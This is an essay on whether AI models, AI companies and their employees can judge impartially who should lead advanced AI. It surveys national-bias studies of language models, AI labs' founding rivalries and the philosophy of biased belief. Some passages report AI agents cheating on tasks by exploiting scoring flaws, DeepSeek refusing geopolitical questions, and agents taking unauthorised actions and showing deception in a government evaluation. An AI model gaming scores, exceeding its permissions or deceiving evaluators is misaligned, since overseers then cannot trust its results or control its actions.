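Many people now ask chatbots about politics, and these chatbots were trained on much of the same writing. A model has no citizenship or relatives in either country, so it might seem able to judge impartially between Americans and Chinese.

Language models do not always favour the country where they were built. In March 2025, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, had four models rate countries and leaders from 1 to 5: OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok, a model from the French company Mistral, and China's DeepSeek. All four rated Russia and China lowest of the countries tested. DeepSeek rated Japan and Taiwan highest, and Emmanuel Macron above Xi Jinping.

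DeepSeek still showed some home bias, rating China and Xi higher than the other models did. But the Western models didn't simply favor their own leaders. Mistral's model rated Macron no higher than the others did, and all four rated Donald Trump negatively.

The training text may explain much of this. Chang and colleagues report that 46% of the documents in the web archive DeepSeek drew on were in English and less than 6% in Chinese. Ratings of Xi and China were also higher when the questions were in Chinese. So users in Shanghai and Chicago could ask the same model the same question and each get an answer closer to what people around them already believe.

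Developers can also restrict what a model tells users. When rating Xi, DeepSeek generated notes about avoiding comment on his domestic policies, then an answer expressing firm support for his leadership. In *Echoes of Power*, Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela (2025) put 50 geopolitical questions to the free web versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek. ChatGPT answered all of them, while DeepSeek refused six, including whether Taiwan belongs to China. Sometimes DeepSeek's website began to show an answer, then replaced it with a suggestion to change the subject. Each model's answers reflected the perspective of its home country, though the two models agreed more often than expected.

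### The same statement from "a person from China"

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested whether models rate the same statement differently when its stated author changes. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 assessments. In one condition the statement had no named author, and in others the researchers attributed it to an AI model, to "a person", or to a person from China, France or the United States.

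When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pair of models. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek's agreement fell the most, by about 6 points overall. On international politics, agreement fell by about 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of about 5 points could have been due to chance.

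DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person", but at 0% when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the one-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the author came from the United States, because the proposal didn't match the American system.

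Germani and Spitale think the models were checking whether a statement fitted the official position of its author's country, rather than showing hostility to Chinese people. This explanation seems right for these examples, but judging statements this way is still a serious fault. A Chinese dissident who argued that the Communist Party shouldn't control advanced AI could get a lower score for disagreeing with the Party.

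They also argue that the models' high agreement when no author is named counts against each model having its own national ideology. This evidence may be weaker than they suggest, because the models wrote the statements themselves and may all write in a moderate style that the others accept. Even with no author named, DeepSeek agreed with its own statements on Taiwan, the most divisive topic, 92% of the time but with Grok 2's only 56%.

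### Swapping aggressor and victim

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing how models judge governments. They wrote 61 imaginary violations of international law and had each model analyse two versions of a case. For example, China attacks the United States in one version and the United States attacks China in the other, with every other fact unchanged. The models had to classify the crime, rate its severity, or argue for one side.

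The researchers tested seven models with public weights. Three were American (Google's Gemma 4 and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS), one was French (Mistral Small 3.2), and three were Chinese (two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.7). Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers and scored how unevenly they treated the countries, from 0 to 15.

All seven models treated rival countries less evenly than invented countries or real ones with no recent conflict. The gap ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma to 2.1 for the smaller Qwen model. Part of Qwen's gap arose because it dismissed a scenario as unrealistic when one country was the aggressor, but not when the other was. The raw scores are noisy, since rewording the opening sentence alone produced a score of about 2.5. Swapping rival countries added another 1.2.

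Of the 202 American–Chinese comparisons in which one country did better, 154 (76%) favoured the United States. But Claude, which judged the comparisons, knew which countries were involved. In a smaller sample, the American share was 79% when Claude could see the countries' names and 54% when Abboud and colleagues hid them. Some of the apparent favouritism may therefore have come from Claude. Hiding the names may also have kept Claude from using relevant knowledge, and with only about 30 comparisons in each condition, chance could explain part of the drop.

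When human annotators and Claude both named a country that an answer favoured, they nearly always named the same one. The annotators could see the countries' names, as Claude could, which makes this agreement less reassuring.

### Comparing models with voting records

While these tests look for unequal treatment, Choi and colleagues looked for error by comparing the answers of four models (GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Alibaba's Qwen3) with how the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had voted. When the models had to choose which of two countries was more irresponsible or uncooperative, all four, including Qwen3, picked China more often than its voting record implied in six of eight areas of the Council's work.

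That record is open to dispute. Choi and colleagues built it from votes on resolutions that failed, giving credit for votes in favour and a larger penalty for votes against. By this measure China is the most cooperative member on international peace and security, and the United States comes fourth. But a country can have a good reason to oppose a resolution, so someone who thinks China is less cooperative than its votes suggest isn't necessarily wrong.

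The simulated votes on 66 failed resolutions are a better test because the real votes are known. In the table, a positive score means the model overstated the country's support for the resolutions. Predicting a vote in favour when the country voted against adds one point, and the reverse mistake subtracts one.

| Country | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +16.0 | +21.0 | +24.5 | +22.3 |
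| United Kingdom | +20.2 | +21.3 | +19.8 | +13.2 |
| France | +17.2 | +19.0 | +17.0 | +13.5 |
| China | −30.0 | +9.2 | +4.0 | +7.0 |
| Russia | −30.0 | +1.8 | −4.8 | +1.5 |

On this test, all four models made the three Western countries look more agreeable than they had been. Only GPT-4o-mini made China look much worse than its record, while the other three made it look slightly better.

Advice to governments shows a different pattern. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and China's Qwen2, 400 foreign-policy scenarios and varied the countries involved. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. This is hard to call a bias for or against any country, because the models might have learned that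 the United States intervenes more often, and a government that gets more aggressive advice isn't necessarily better off. Jensen and colleagues accept that such decisions often have no objectively correct answer.

### Whether a model can be a neutral judge

The evidence so far suggests that AI models aren't neutral judges of whether the United States or China should control advanced AI. Most of the tests found a tilt towards the United States or against China, even in Chinese models. Some of that tilt could reflect real differences between the two governments, but a reader can't tell how much from a model's answer alone. The tests also used older or smaller models than the best ones now available, whose biases could be weaker or run in another direction.

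AI models learned from overlapping text, so asking several of them doesn't produce independent judgments. If their errors correlated at 0.8, four models would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent judges. Asking one model a thousand times would mostly measure how consistent it is. A writer who quotes a chatbot's support for an American lead may just be repeating the views of other writers whose text it learned from.

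Models have the advantage of being easier than people to test for national bias. A person who has just judged an American plan will recognise the same plan with China's name on it and may adjust her answer to look fair. A model can judge each version in a fresh conversation, with no record of the other, so anyone can test it on the exact question they care about and discard its answer if it changes with the country's name.

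Removing countries' names does not fully hide their identities. When Abboud and colleagues replaced only the names, a model could still identify both countries in more than 40% of the cases involving rivals. After they also removed leaders, capitals and other clues, it could do so in about 10%. A description of how China is governed would contain more identifying clues than a story about an imaginary attack on a town called Eastville.

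A model could pass such a test by giving every government the same score, so passing wouldn't make it right. Models are more useful for narrower tasks that a person can check, such as finding court rulings that an American report left out or listing facts that a Chinese reader would use to dispute the report.

The companies that build the models also have a stake in the answer, because several of them are candidates to control advanced AI. They choose the models' training data and instructions, and what their websites block. If Claude concluded that Anthropic should lead, Anthropic's competitors would have good reason to want an assessment from another source.

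## AI companies' arguments that they should lead

AI companies argue about who should control advanced AI much as countries do, and several leading companies exist because their founders distrusted whoever was ahead at the time. Having colleagues, a salary and often shares in a company could make its staff want it to win, much as national loyalty does for citizens of a country, even though nobody is born into a company or learns its history at school.

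### Why the founders built AI themselves

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that "almost definitely" no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the London lab run by Demis Hassabis, the year before. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and in OpenAI's own posts.

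Altman and Musk founded OpenAI that December with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. Brockman hoped it would be a neutral group that shifted the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk was more worried about DeepMind. In 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. These emails record Musk's fears about DeepMind and are poor evidence of what Hassabis wanted.

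In September 2017, less than two years after founding OpenAI to keep AGI out of the wrong hands, its founders were negotiating a new structure for it. Brockman and Sutskever shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but they had the same worry about Musk. They told him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. Musk had said he didn't want such control, and they replied that his conduct in the negotiation suggested otherwise. He called their email the final straw.

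OpenAI published some of the emails while it was fighting Musk in court, so it had a reason to choose ones that made him look bad. The lawsuit made public others that OpenAI hadn't chosen, and the founders' distrust of one another is clear in both sets.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company explained that it builds frontier models because some safety research is possible only on the most capable systems, and so requires an organisation that can build them and puts safety first. It has since also made a more competitive argument. The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted a passage that describes Anthropic's position as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to less careful developers. The commenter thought the real risk was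 that the rich and powerful would monopolise the technology. That could happen even if a company were very good at preventing accidents.

Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause. The company, now part of SpaceX, announced that its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. Musk also presented this goal as a safety plan. In April 2023, he told Fox News that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. This argument is much weaker than Anthropic's, since people experiment on animals they find interesting, such as mice.

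### The argument they share

OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that they should build advanced AI because it is coming anyway and the company that would probably lead without them can't be trusted with it. Musk gave the same kind of reasons for backing OpenAI. Anthropic reasons similarly about the United States and China.

The argument that a careful company should lead can be a good one. If a reckless company is about to build something dangerous, a careful one helps no one by staying out to keep its conscience clear. A careful company at the frontier can also find problems early and develop methods that its rivals copy.

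But the claim that advanced AI is "coming anyway" is partly a prediction about what other people will do, and a company that acts on it makes it more likely to come true. OpenAI trained several of the people who founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI. In 2015, Altman thought nobody could stop the race to build advanced AI. By entering it, he may have given it at least two more competitors. Even if advanced AI was inevitable, its arrival date wasn't fixed, and an extra competitor may have brought it forward.

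Trying to lead is also expensive. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. A company that raises that much has to satisfy its funders, which may make it harder to be as careful as its founders intended.

A company that accepts this argument also has no obvious point at which to stop, because some rival will nearly always seem less careful. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, argues that the AI labs are more afraid than ever but can't stop because of how each was founded. OpenAI did try to set a stopping point in its 2018 charter, which promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. However, OpenAI would judge whether a rival met that description, and a company founded on distrust of its rivals is unlikely to judge them generously.

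### Why the companies can't all be right

Suppose five companies are each 80% confident that they are the safest. Their probabilities add up to 400%, but at most one company can be the safest, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%.

If one company is right, the other four have each assigned an 80% probability to a false claim. Well-calibrated people are right four times in five when they say 80%, but at most one of these five companies is right. Forecasters often measure such errors with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better. The company that is right scores 0.04 and each of the others scores 0.64, for an average of 0.52. The average would have been 0.16 if all five had said 20%, and 0.25 if they had all said 50%.

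The calculation doesn't show which companies are overconfident. One of them might have excellent evidence that justifies its 80% confidence, in which case the other four companies' figures should add up to only 20%. But an outsider can't identify that company by its confidence, because all five are equally confident.

A company might fairly reply that it doesn't need to be the safest, only safer than whoever would lead in its place. If five companies rank from A, the most careful, to E, the least careful, four of them can truthfully name a less careful rival. Company B would make the world safer by overtaking C, D or E, but more dangerous by overtaking A. Before B's staff conclude that they should lead, they need to compare themselves with A as seriously as with E, and the argument about reckless rivals gives them no reason to do so.

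### Why staff trust their own company

Employees may be confident in their company because they already trusted it when they chose to work there. People who lose that trust often leave, so those who remain would be a confident group even if working there had never changed anyone's mind. Staff may also know things that outsiders don't, or hold shares that would be worth more if the company led, or simply be loyal to it. These explanations can all be true of the same person, but they predict different things:

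| Source of confidence | In the first years at the company | After selling all their shares | After moving to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a company they already trusted | High from the first day | Little change | Prefer the rival, but already did before moving |
| Inside knowledge | Changes as they learn specific facts | Little change | Agree with people who moved the other way |
| Equity | Rises as their shares gain value | Falls | Shifts once they hold the rival's shares |
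| Loyalty | Grows with time and friendships | Little change | Shifts slowly towards the new colleagues |

Employees clearly know things about their own company that outsiders don't. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had used its power to delay model releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control. An employee who knew about those delays had a reason to trust OpenAI that most outsiders lacked. But judging OpenAI the safest company requires comparing it with its rivals, and that employee probably knew far less about what Anthropic or Google had delayed, because insiders learn about rivals mostly through news reports and gossip.

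Knowing more can also make people less confident. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Some of them considered executives out of touch with the risks, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026). The sources are a small share of the companies' thousands of employees, and the most worried employees are the most likely to talk to a journalist. They could also, without contradiction, think that their own company is dangerous and that its rivals are worse.

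The evidence about equity mostly concerns what people say, not what they believe. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked about $2 million in shares, or 85% of his family's net worth, by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Most people would find that hard, so a company whose departing staff don't criticise it may look more trusted than it is.

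*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept a concern about safety, capability or accuracy to themselves in a meeting. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted by the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity. A marketing agency ran the survey and it is unclear which workers it reached, so these percentages may not apply to leading labs. If they are even roughly right, executives will tend to overestimate how much their staff agree with them.

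People can stay loyal to a company after it fires them. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they described themselves as "immensely proud" to have been part of the team and said that the freedom to disagree openly had made OpenAI special, but they also accused the company of damaging that freedom. Their pride might be loyalty, or an accurate memory of a good place to work. They also had an interest in presenting their own conduct as normal for OpenAI, and they did present it that way.

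Former staff are useful witnesses because they know the company and no longer need its approval, but many left because they were unhappy. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to draw attention to what he considers irresponsible AI development, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). His resignation shows that not everyone at Anthropic shared the company's confidence, but not whether Anthropic is more or less careful than OpenAI, which also has unhappy former employees.

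Surveying people who have worked at two AI companies could help separate in-group bias from inside knowledge. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI fired, had previously worked at Anthropic. Suppose 40 people have moved from company A to company B, and 40 from B to A. If 30 in each group call their current employer safer, their answers give no reason to think either company is better. If 30 of those who moved to B and 28 of those who moved to A say B is safer, inside knowledge becomes a much better explanation. Ideally, the survey would include people who moved for unrelated reasons, such as a spouse's job, since people who left in anger may judge their old employer harshly.

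Nobody seems to have published such a survey. AIWI and Coventry University are surveying employees of frontier labs, but AIWI has promised not to compare or rank companies. The promise probably encourages honesty, because employees' answers can't help or hurt their employer, but it also means the survey won't show whose confidence is justified.

### What outside tests show

Outsiders can at least compare the companies' models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

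| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Knowing that a model is Google's helps little in predicting how often it cheated, since one Google model cheated nearly eight times as often as another. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation, which may explain part of the gap, but Neon and Hydrogen belong to the same generation and still differ by a factor of more than two. The developer is more informative for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models took the first seven places, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026)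 (roughly, "OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors").

The companies' ranking depends on the test. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Anthropic got the highest overall grade from the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can therefore each cite an outside assessment that puts them first, just as the United States and China can each cite a measure of AI progress that favors them. None of these assessments is enough to show who should lead.

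Gray Swan's independence also needs some scrutiny. Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, also leads OpenAI's safety panel (Fortune, 2025), and OpenAI's models had the four lowest cheating rates. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the results. It is also working with Nvidia on new tests, but it still reported that an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable to prompt injection. The cheating results may well be right, but they would be more convincing if testers with no ties to any of the companies reproduced them.

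A good rank doesn't make a model safe, either. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British government evaluation.

Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The auditors may examine the companies themselves as well as their models, but how much they learn will depend on what the companies let them see. Altman promised outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

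A company that does badly in such assessments can reply that they miss its culture and intentions. This is partly true. No test of a released model can measure whether engineers feel free to raise concerns without fear, which Korbak and colleagues call an "essential safety mechanism". A cheating rate also can't show what executives would do if a safety check threatened an important launch, or whether one person would end up controlling AGI, which was the OpenAI founders' original fear.

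But an outsider has little reason to accept a company's description of its intentions, since a careless company would describe itself in much the same way. Intentions and culture can also change quickly. OpenAI's founders lost trust in one another within two years, and the researchers it fired believed that people might now lose their jobs for conduct that had been normal a month earlier.

Some important aspects of a company's culture do leave evidence that outsiders could examine. The Future of Life Institute, for example, looked at OpenAI's rules as well as its models, and recommended that its leaders lose their power to override its Safety Advisory Group. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the safety committee of OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer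 by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could start by publishing which models its committee held back, for how long and why, and its rivals could do the same.

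## How much a suspected bias should lower confidence

Suppose an American engineer at Anthropic believes that an American lead in advanced AI would be best for everyone. She then realises that if she had grown up in Shanghai and joined DeepSeek, she would probably believe the same about a Chinese lead. She has learned nothing new about either country, so whether she should become less confident depends on whether the realisation is evidence that her own judgment is unreliable.

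### If she had grown up in Shanghai

A debunking argument holds that a belief loses support because what caused it has no connection with its truth. Suppose the engineer believes that an American lead would be best for everyone because she grew up in America. Where she grew up has no bearing on whether the belief is true. She would therefore hold it whether or not it was true, so her holding it is no evidence that it is true. John Stuart Mill made a similar point about religion in *On Liberty*, writing that the causes that make someone a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

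The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed the problem in his own work. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later realised that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction is between sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences whose truth also depends on the world. Cohen found the pattern disturbing because studying at Oxford was "no reason to think that the distinction is sound" (quoted in Vavova 2016, *Irrelevant Influences*).

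If learning that a different upbringing would have changed a belief were enough to refute it, hardly any beliefs would survive. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* gives the example of someone who would have believed that the earth was flat if a tribe of flat-earthers had raised him, but who has no reason to doubt that it is round.

The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) believes his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is named Owen. The memory causes his belief and also justifies it. The engineer may have learned about the internment of Uyghurs because she grew up in a country where newspapers could report it. Her upbringing would then have produced her belief partly by giving her better evidence.

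The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further and suggested that someone with good reasons for a belief can simply count it as luck that her upbringing led her to them. Vavova thinks this is too easy. She imagines an experiment in which people read data about whether pets help chronically ill patients and become convinced that they do. The researchers then tell them that half the group, chosen in advance, had watched a video with subliminal messages that made them misread the data. A participant can't reasonably argue that since pets do help, she must have been in the lucky half. The researcher who ran the experiment could also have been influenced by subliminal messages, but she has no particular reason to think so.

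### Whose upbringing to compare

Vavova concludes that people should lose confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. To judge this independently, they have to set aside the belief in question and the arguments for it. They don't have to prove that they are reliable before they believe anything, which nobody could do. Cohen had reason to worry because he considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy, yet at least one of them was producing graduates with a false belief. He could have worried less if he had known, for example, that Harvard's professors were much more charismatic than Oxford's and tended to win students over that way.

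The engineer can say something like this about Shanghai. China's government censors the news and, as one reply in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* points out, blocks Wikipedia, so people there have less chance to discover that their government is wrong. This is an independent reason because it concerns what people can find out. She can't also argue that open societies would use AI more wisely, since that is part of the case she is supposed to set aside.

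But censorship doesn't explain why people in other free countries disagree with her. In Pew's 2025 survey, Canadians and Germans also trusted the United States more than China to regulate AI, but by much smaller margins than Americans did. She has no obvious reason to think Canadian newspapers are worse than American ones at reporting how American power affects foreigners. If she had grown up in Toronto, she would probably still have preferred an American lead to a Chinese one, but less strongly. In Mexico City, she might have preferred a Chinese lead. Comparing herself only with people in Shanghai makes her upbringing look better than a wider comparison would.

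Her evidence is probably too unclear for her to calculate how much to lower her confidence. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* calls situations like this gray cases, in which learning where a belief came from is a reason to worry about it and investigate further, but not enough to justify giving it up. She could start by reading Canadian and Mexican critics of American power, since theirs are the arguments she is most likely to have missed because of her upbringing.

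### When an equal disagrees

The engineer may be troubled only because intelligent people in Shanghai disagree with her. White thinks that worries about where beliefs come from are justified, if at all, only by other problems, such as disagreement. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everyone in the same way, nobody would disagree, but their beliefs would still be suspect.

Philosophers disagree about how to respond when an equally capable person reaches a different conclusion. Adam Elga argued in 2007 that if you considered someone as likely as yourself to be right before you heard her answer, you should give her answer as much weight as your own. Otherwise you would be treating the disagreement itself as evidence that you are the better judge. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that a person who has in fact judged the evidence correctly can keep her conclusion even if an equally capable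 person disagrees, though he had moved away from this view by 2010. The difficulty with the 2005 view is that a person who misjudged the evidence will also think she judged it correctly.

Elga's rule applies only when opponents regard each other as equals. He thought they seldom do on a question such as abortion, because they also disagree about many related questions. An American and a Chinese engineer who disagree about AI probably also disagree about Taiwan, Xinjiang and the invasion of Iraq, and each can cite the other's answers as evidence of poor judgment. But those answers may come from the same loyalties as their views on AI, in which case a difference on Taiwan adds little to what each already knew about the other.

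People also tend to suspect bias only in those who disagree with them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam kept his political views when his Harvard colleague Robert Nozick disagreed, partly because he thought something other than reason was influencing Nozick. He may have been right, but someone who discounts a critic's view because the critic is patriotic should discount a patriotic supporter's view by the same amount.

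Some philosophers think that two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence, for instance because one cares more about simple explanations and the other about explanations that cover more cases. The engineer could then be rational even though she would have been equally rational to believe the opposite. Vavova accepts that this may be possible, but notes that people also break their own standards. The engineer does this if she asks who paid for a study only when she dislikes its results. Even if she and her Chinese counterpart are both rational, at most one of them is right.

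### What a compatriot's agreement is worth

Suppose the engineer puts the probability that an American lead would be best for everyone at 50%, and then an American colleague tells her that he is sure it would be. How much this should move her depends on how likely he was to say so in each case. If he would endorse the claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.80 if it were false, her confidence should rise to

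0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

An outsider, such as a Brazilian, might endorse the claim with probability 0.60 if it were true and only 0.30 if it were false. Her endorsement should raise the engineer's confidence to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30), or 67%. She is less likely than an American to agree, but her agreement is stronger evidence because it depends more on whether the claim is true. It would take about four Americans who had reached their views independently to provide as much evidence.

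The same figures make an American's disagreement very informative. He would reject the claim with probability 0.05 if it were true and 0.20 if it were false, so his rejection should lower the engineer's confidence from 50% to 20%. The Brazilian's rejection would lower it only to 36%. Criticism from someone who had to overcome loyalty to his country is better evidence than criticism from a stranger, though his compatriots sometimes dismiss it as disloyal. This doesn't apply to someone who criticises his country whatever it does. If he would reject the claim 90% of the time whether or not it was true, the engineer learns nothing from his rejection.

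She can also treat her own conviction as testimony. If people with her background end up convinced 95% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false, being convinced should raise her confidence only from 50% to about 54%. If the two rates were equal, she should return to 50%. She shouldn't go below 50%, because finding that a belief has no support isn't evidence against it.

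These calculations cover only the fact that someone holds a belief. If the American colleague shows her a court ruling she hadn't seen, she should judge the ruling for herself, and it may be worth much more than his opinion. She should still allow for the possibility that he left out rulings that went the other way.

The probabilities here are invented, and nobody has measured them for this question. A researcher could roughly estimate them from claims that people can check, such as a claim that a country will keep a promise to its allies. If Americans endorse flattering claims about America nearly as often when the claims are false as when they are true, their endorsement of a flattering claim that nobody can yet check deserves little weight.

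### How large the bias would have to be

A bias can be real without being large enough to change the answer. Suppose the engineer rates how good each country's lead would be for the world, on a scale from 0 to 100, and puts the United States 30 points ahead. Her judgment is the sum of two parts:

judged advantage = true advantage + bias

Suppose someone estimates that the United States would be 30 points better than another country at controlling advanced AI, but suspects she is biased toward the United States. If her bias is between 0 and 20 points, the true advantage is between 10 and 30, and the United States is still better. If her bias could be as large as 45 points, the true advantage is between −15 and 30, and she no longer knows which country is better. Finding that she has some bias doesn't tell her which range applies.

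Policies can do harm, so even a real advantage may be too small to act on. Suppose that trying to secure an American lead would do 15 points of harm, perhaps by making both countries less careful, and that China would lead if the United States didn't try.

| Possible bias | True American advantage | Is an American lead better? | Advantage after 15 points of harm | Is it worth pursuing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
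| 0 to 10 | 20 to 30 | Yes | 5 to 15 | Yes |
| 0 to 20 | 10 to 30 | Yes | −5 to 15 | Unclear |
| 0 to 45 | −15 to 30 | Unclear | −30 to 15 | Unclear |
| −20 to 20 | 10 to 50 | Yes | −5 to 35 | Unclear |

The second row may describe many people. After correcting for any plausible amount of bias, they would still prefer their own country but would no longer support an expensive race. The last row covers the case where the engineer is biased against the United States, so the true advantage could be larger than she thinks.

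A range also doesn't show which values are more likely. If every bias from 0 to 45 points were equally likely, there would still be a 67% chance that the United States is better, because it stays ahead if the bias is below 30. Its average true advantage would be 7.5 points. So "unclear" doesn't have to mean fifty-fifty, and the engineer could still reasonably bet on the United States if being wrong wouldn't do much more harm than being right would do good.

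Estimating the range is the hard part. The gap between how Americans and outsiders rate the United States is only a rough guide, and people's estimates of their own bias are likely to be too low because of the bias blind spot.

### Correcting too much

Someone who has just read about national bias can easily overcorrect for it. Suppose an American judges the United States to be 12 points better than China, and only 2 of those points come from loyalty. He assumes he is as biased as everyone else, subtracts 20 points, and concludes that China would be better by 8. Subtracting only the 2 points would have left the United States ahead by 10, close to his first answer.

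People can be biased against their own country too. Some dislike the party in power, or belong to a social circle where praising the country is embarrassing. People also know their own country's failures in more detail than any other country's. A reply in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* may be an example, though the writer's nationality is unclear. The writer listed specific complaints about American inequality and billionaires, then admitted knowing little about Xi's administration but assumed it was less corrupt and cared more about its people. It is a mistake to compare one country's known faults with another's assumed virtues, whichever country the comparison favours.

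Another possible correction is to split the difference between the two sides, but this works only if their biases are equal and opposite. Suppose the United States is actually 10 points better than China. If an American says 20 and a Chinese official says 0, the midpoint is exactly right. But if the official says −60 instead, the midpoint drops to −20, and China appears clearly better. Every two points of exaggeration move the result by one point, so if both sides expect an outsider to split the difference, both have a reason to exaggerate.

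Elga's rule doesn't require anyone to do this, because it gives equal weight only to people who seemed equally reliable beforehand. If an official would have said −60 whatever the evidence, that answer deserves almost no weight, for the same reason that the colleague's endorsement was worth only four points. Fairness means applying the same test of reliability to both sides, even though their answers may then get very different weights.

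### When the remaining reasons point both ways

Even if the engineer corrects perfectly for her loyalty, she may still not know whether an American lead would be best for everyone, because a fair judge would face the same difficulty. An American lead might give a government with independent courts time to make AI safe. But pursuing it might also convince Beijing that it has to race, or give a future president powers that the courts can't control. Her loyalty may have made her more confident than the evidence justified.

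Philosophers call a problem like this cluelessness, which means being unable to tell whether an act's distant effects are good or bad on balance. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes two kinds. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they later conceive, and a descendant of one of those children could become a murderous dictator. But not helping her could have the same result, and there is no reason to think either choice is more likely to lead to it. Greaves calls cases like this simple, and in them people can give the two possibilities equal probability and ignore both.

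Greaves's complex cases have specific reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a charity that hands out bed nets to prevent malaria saves children's lives, which also affects the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments that this effect is good and serious arguments that it is bad, and it could be larger than the direct benefit. The arguments aren't symmetrical, so they don't cancel out. The reasons for and against an American lead in AI seem to be of this kind. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

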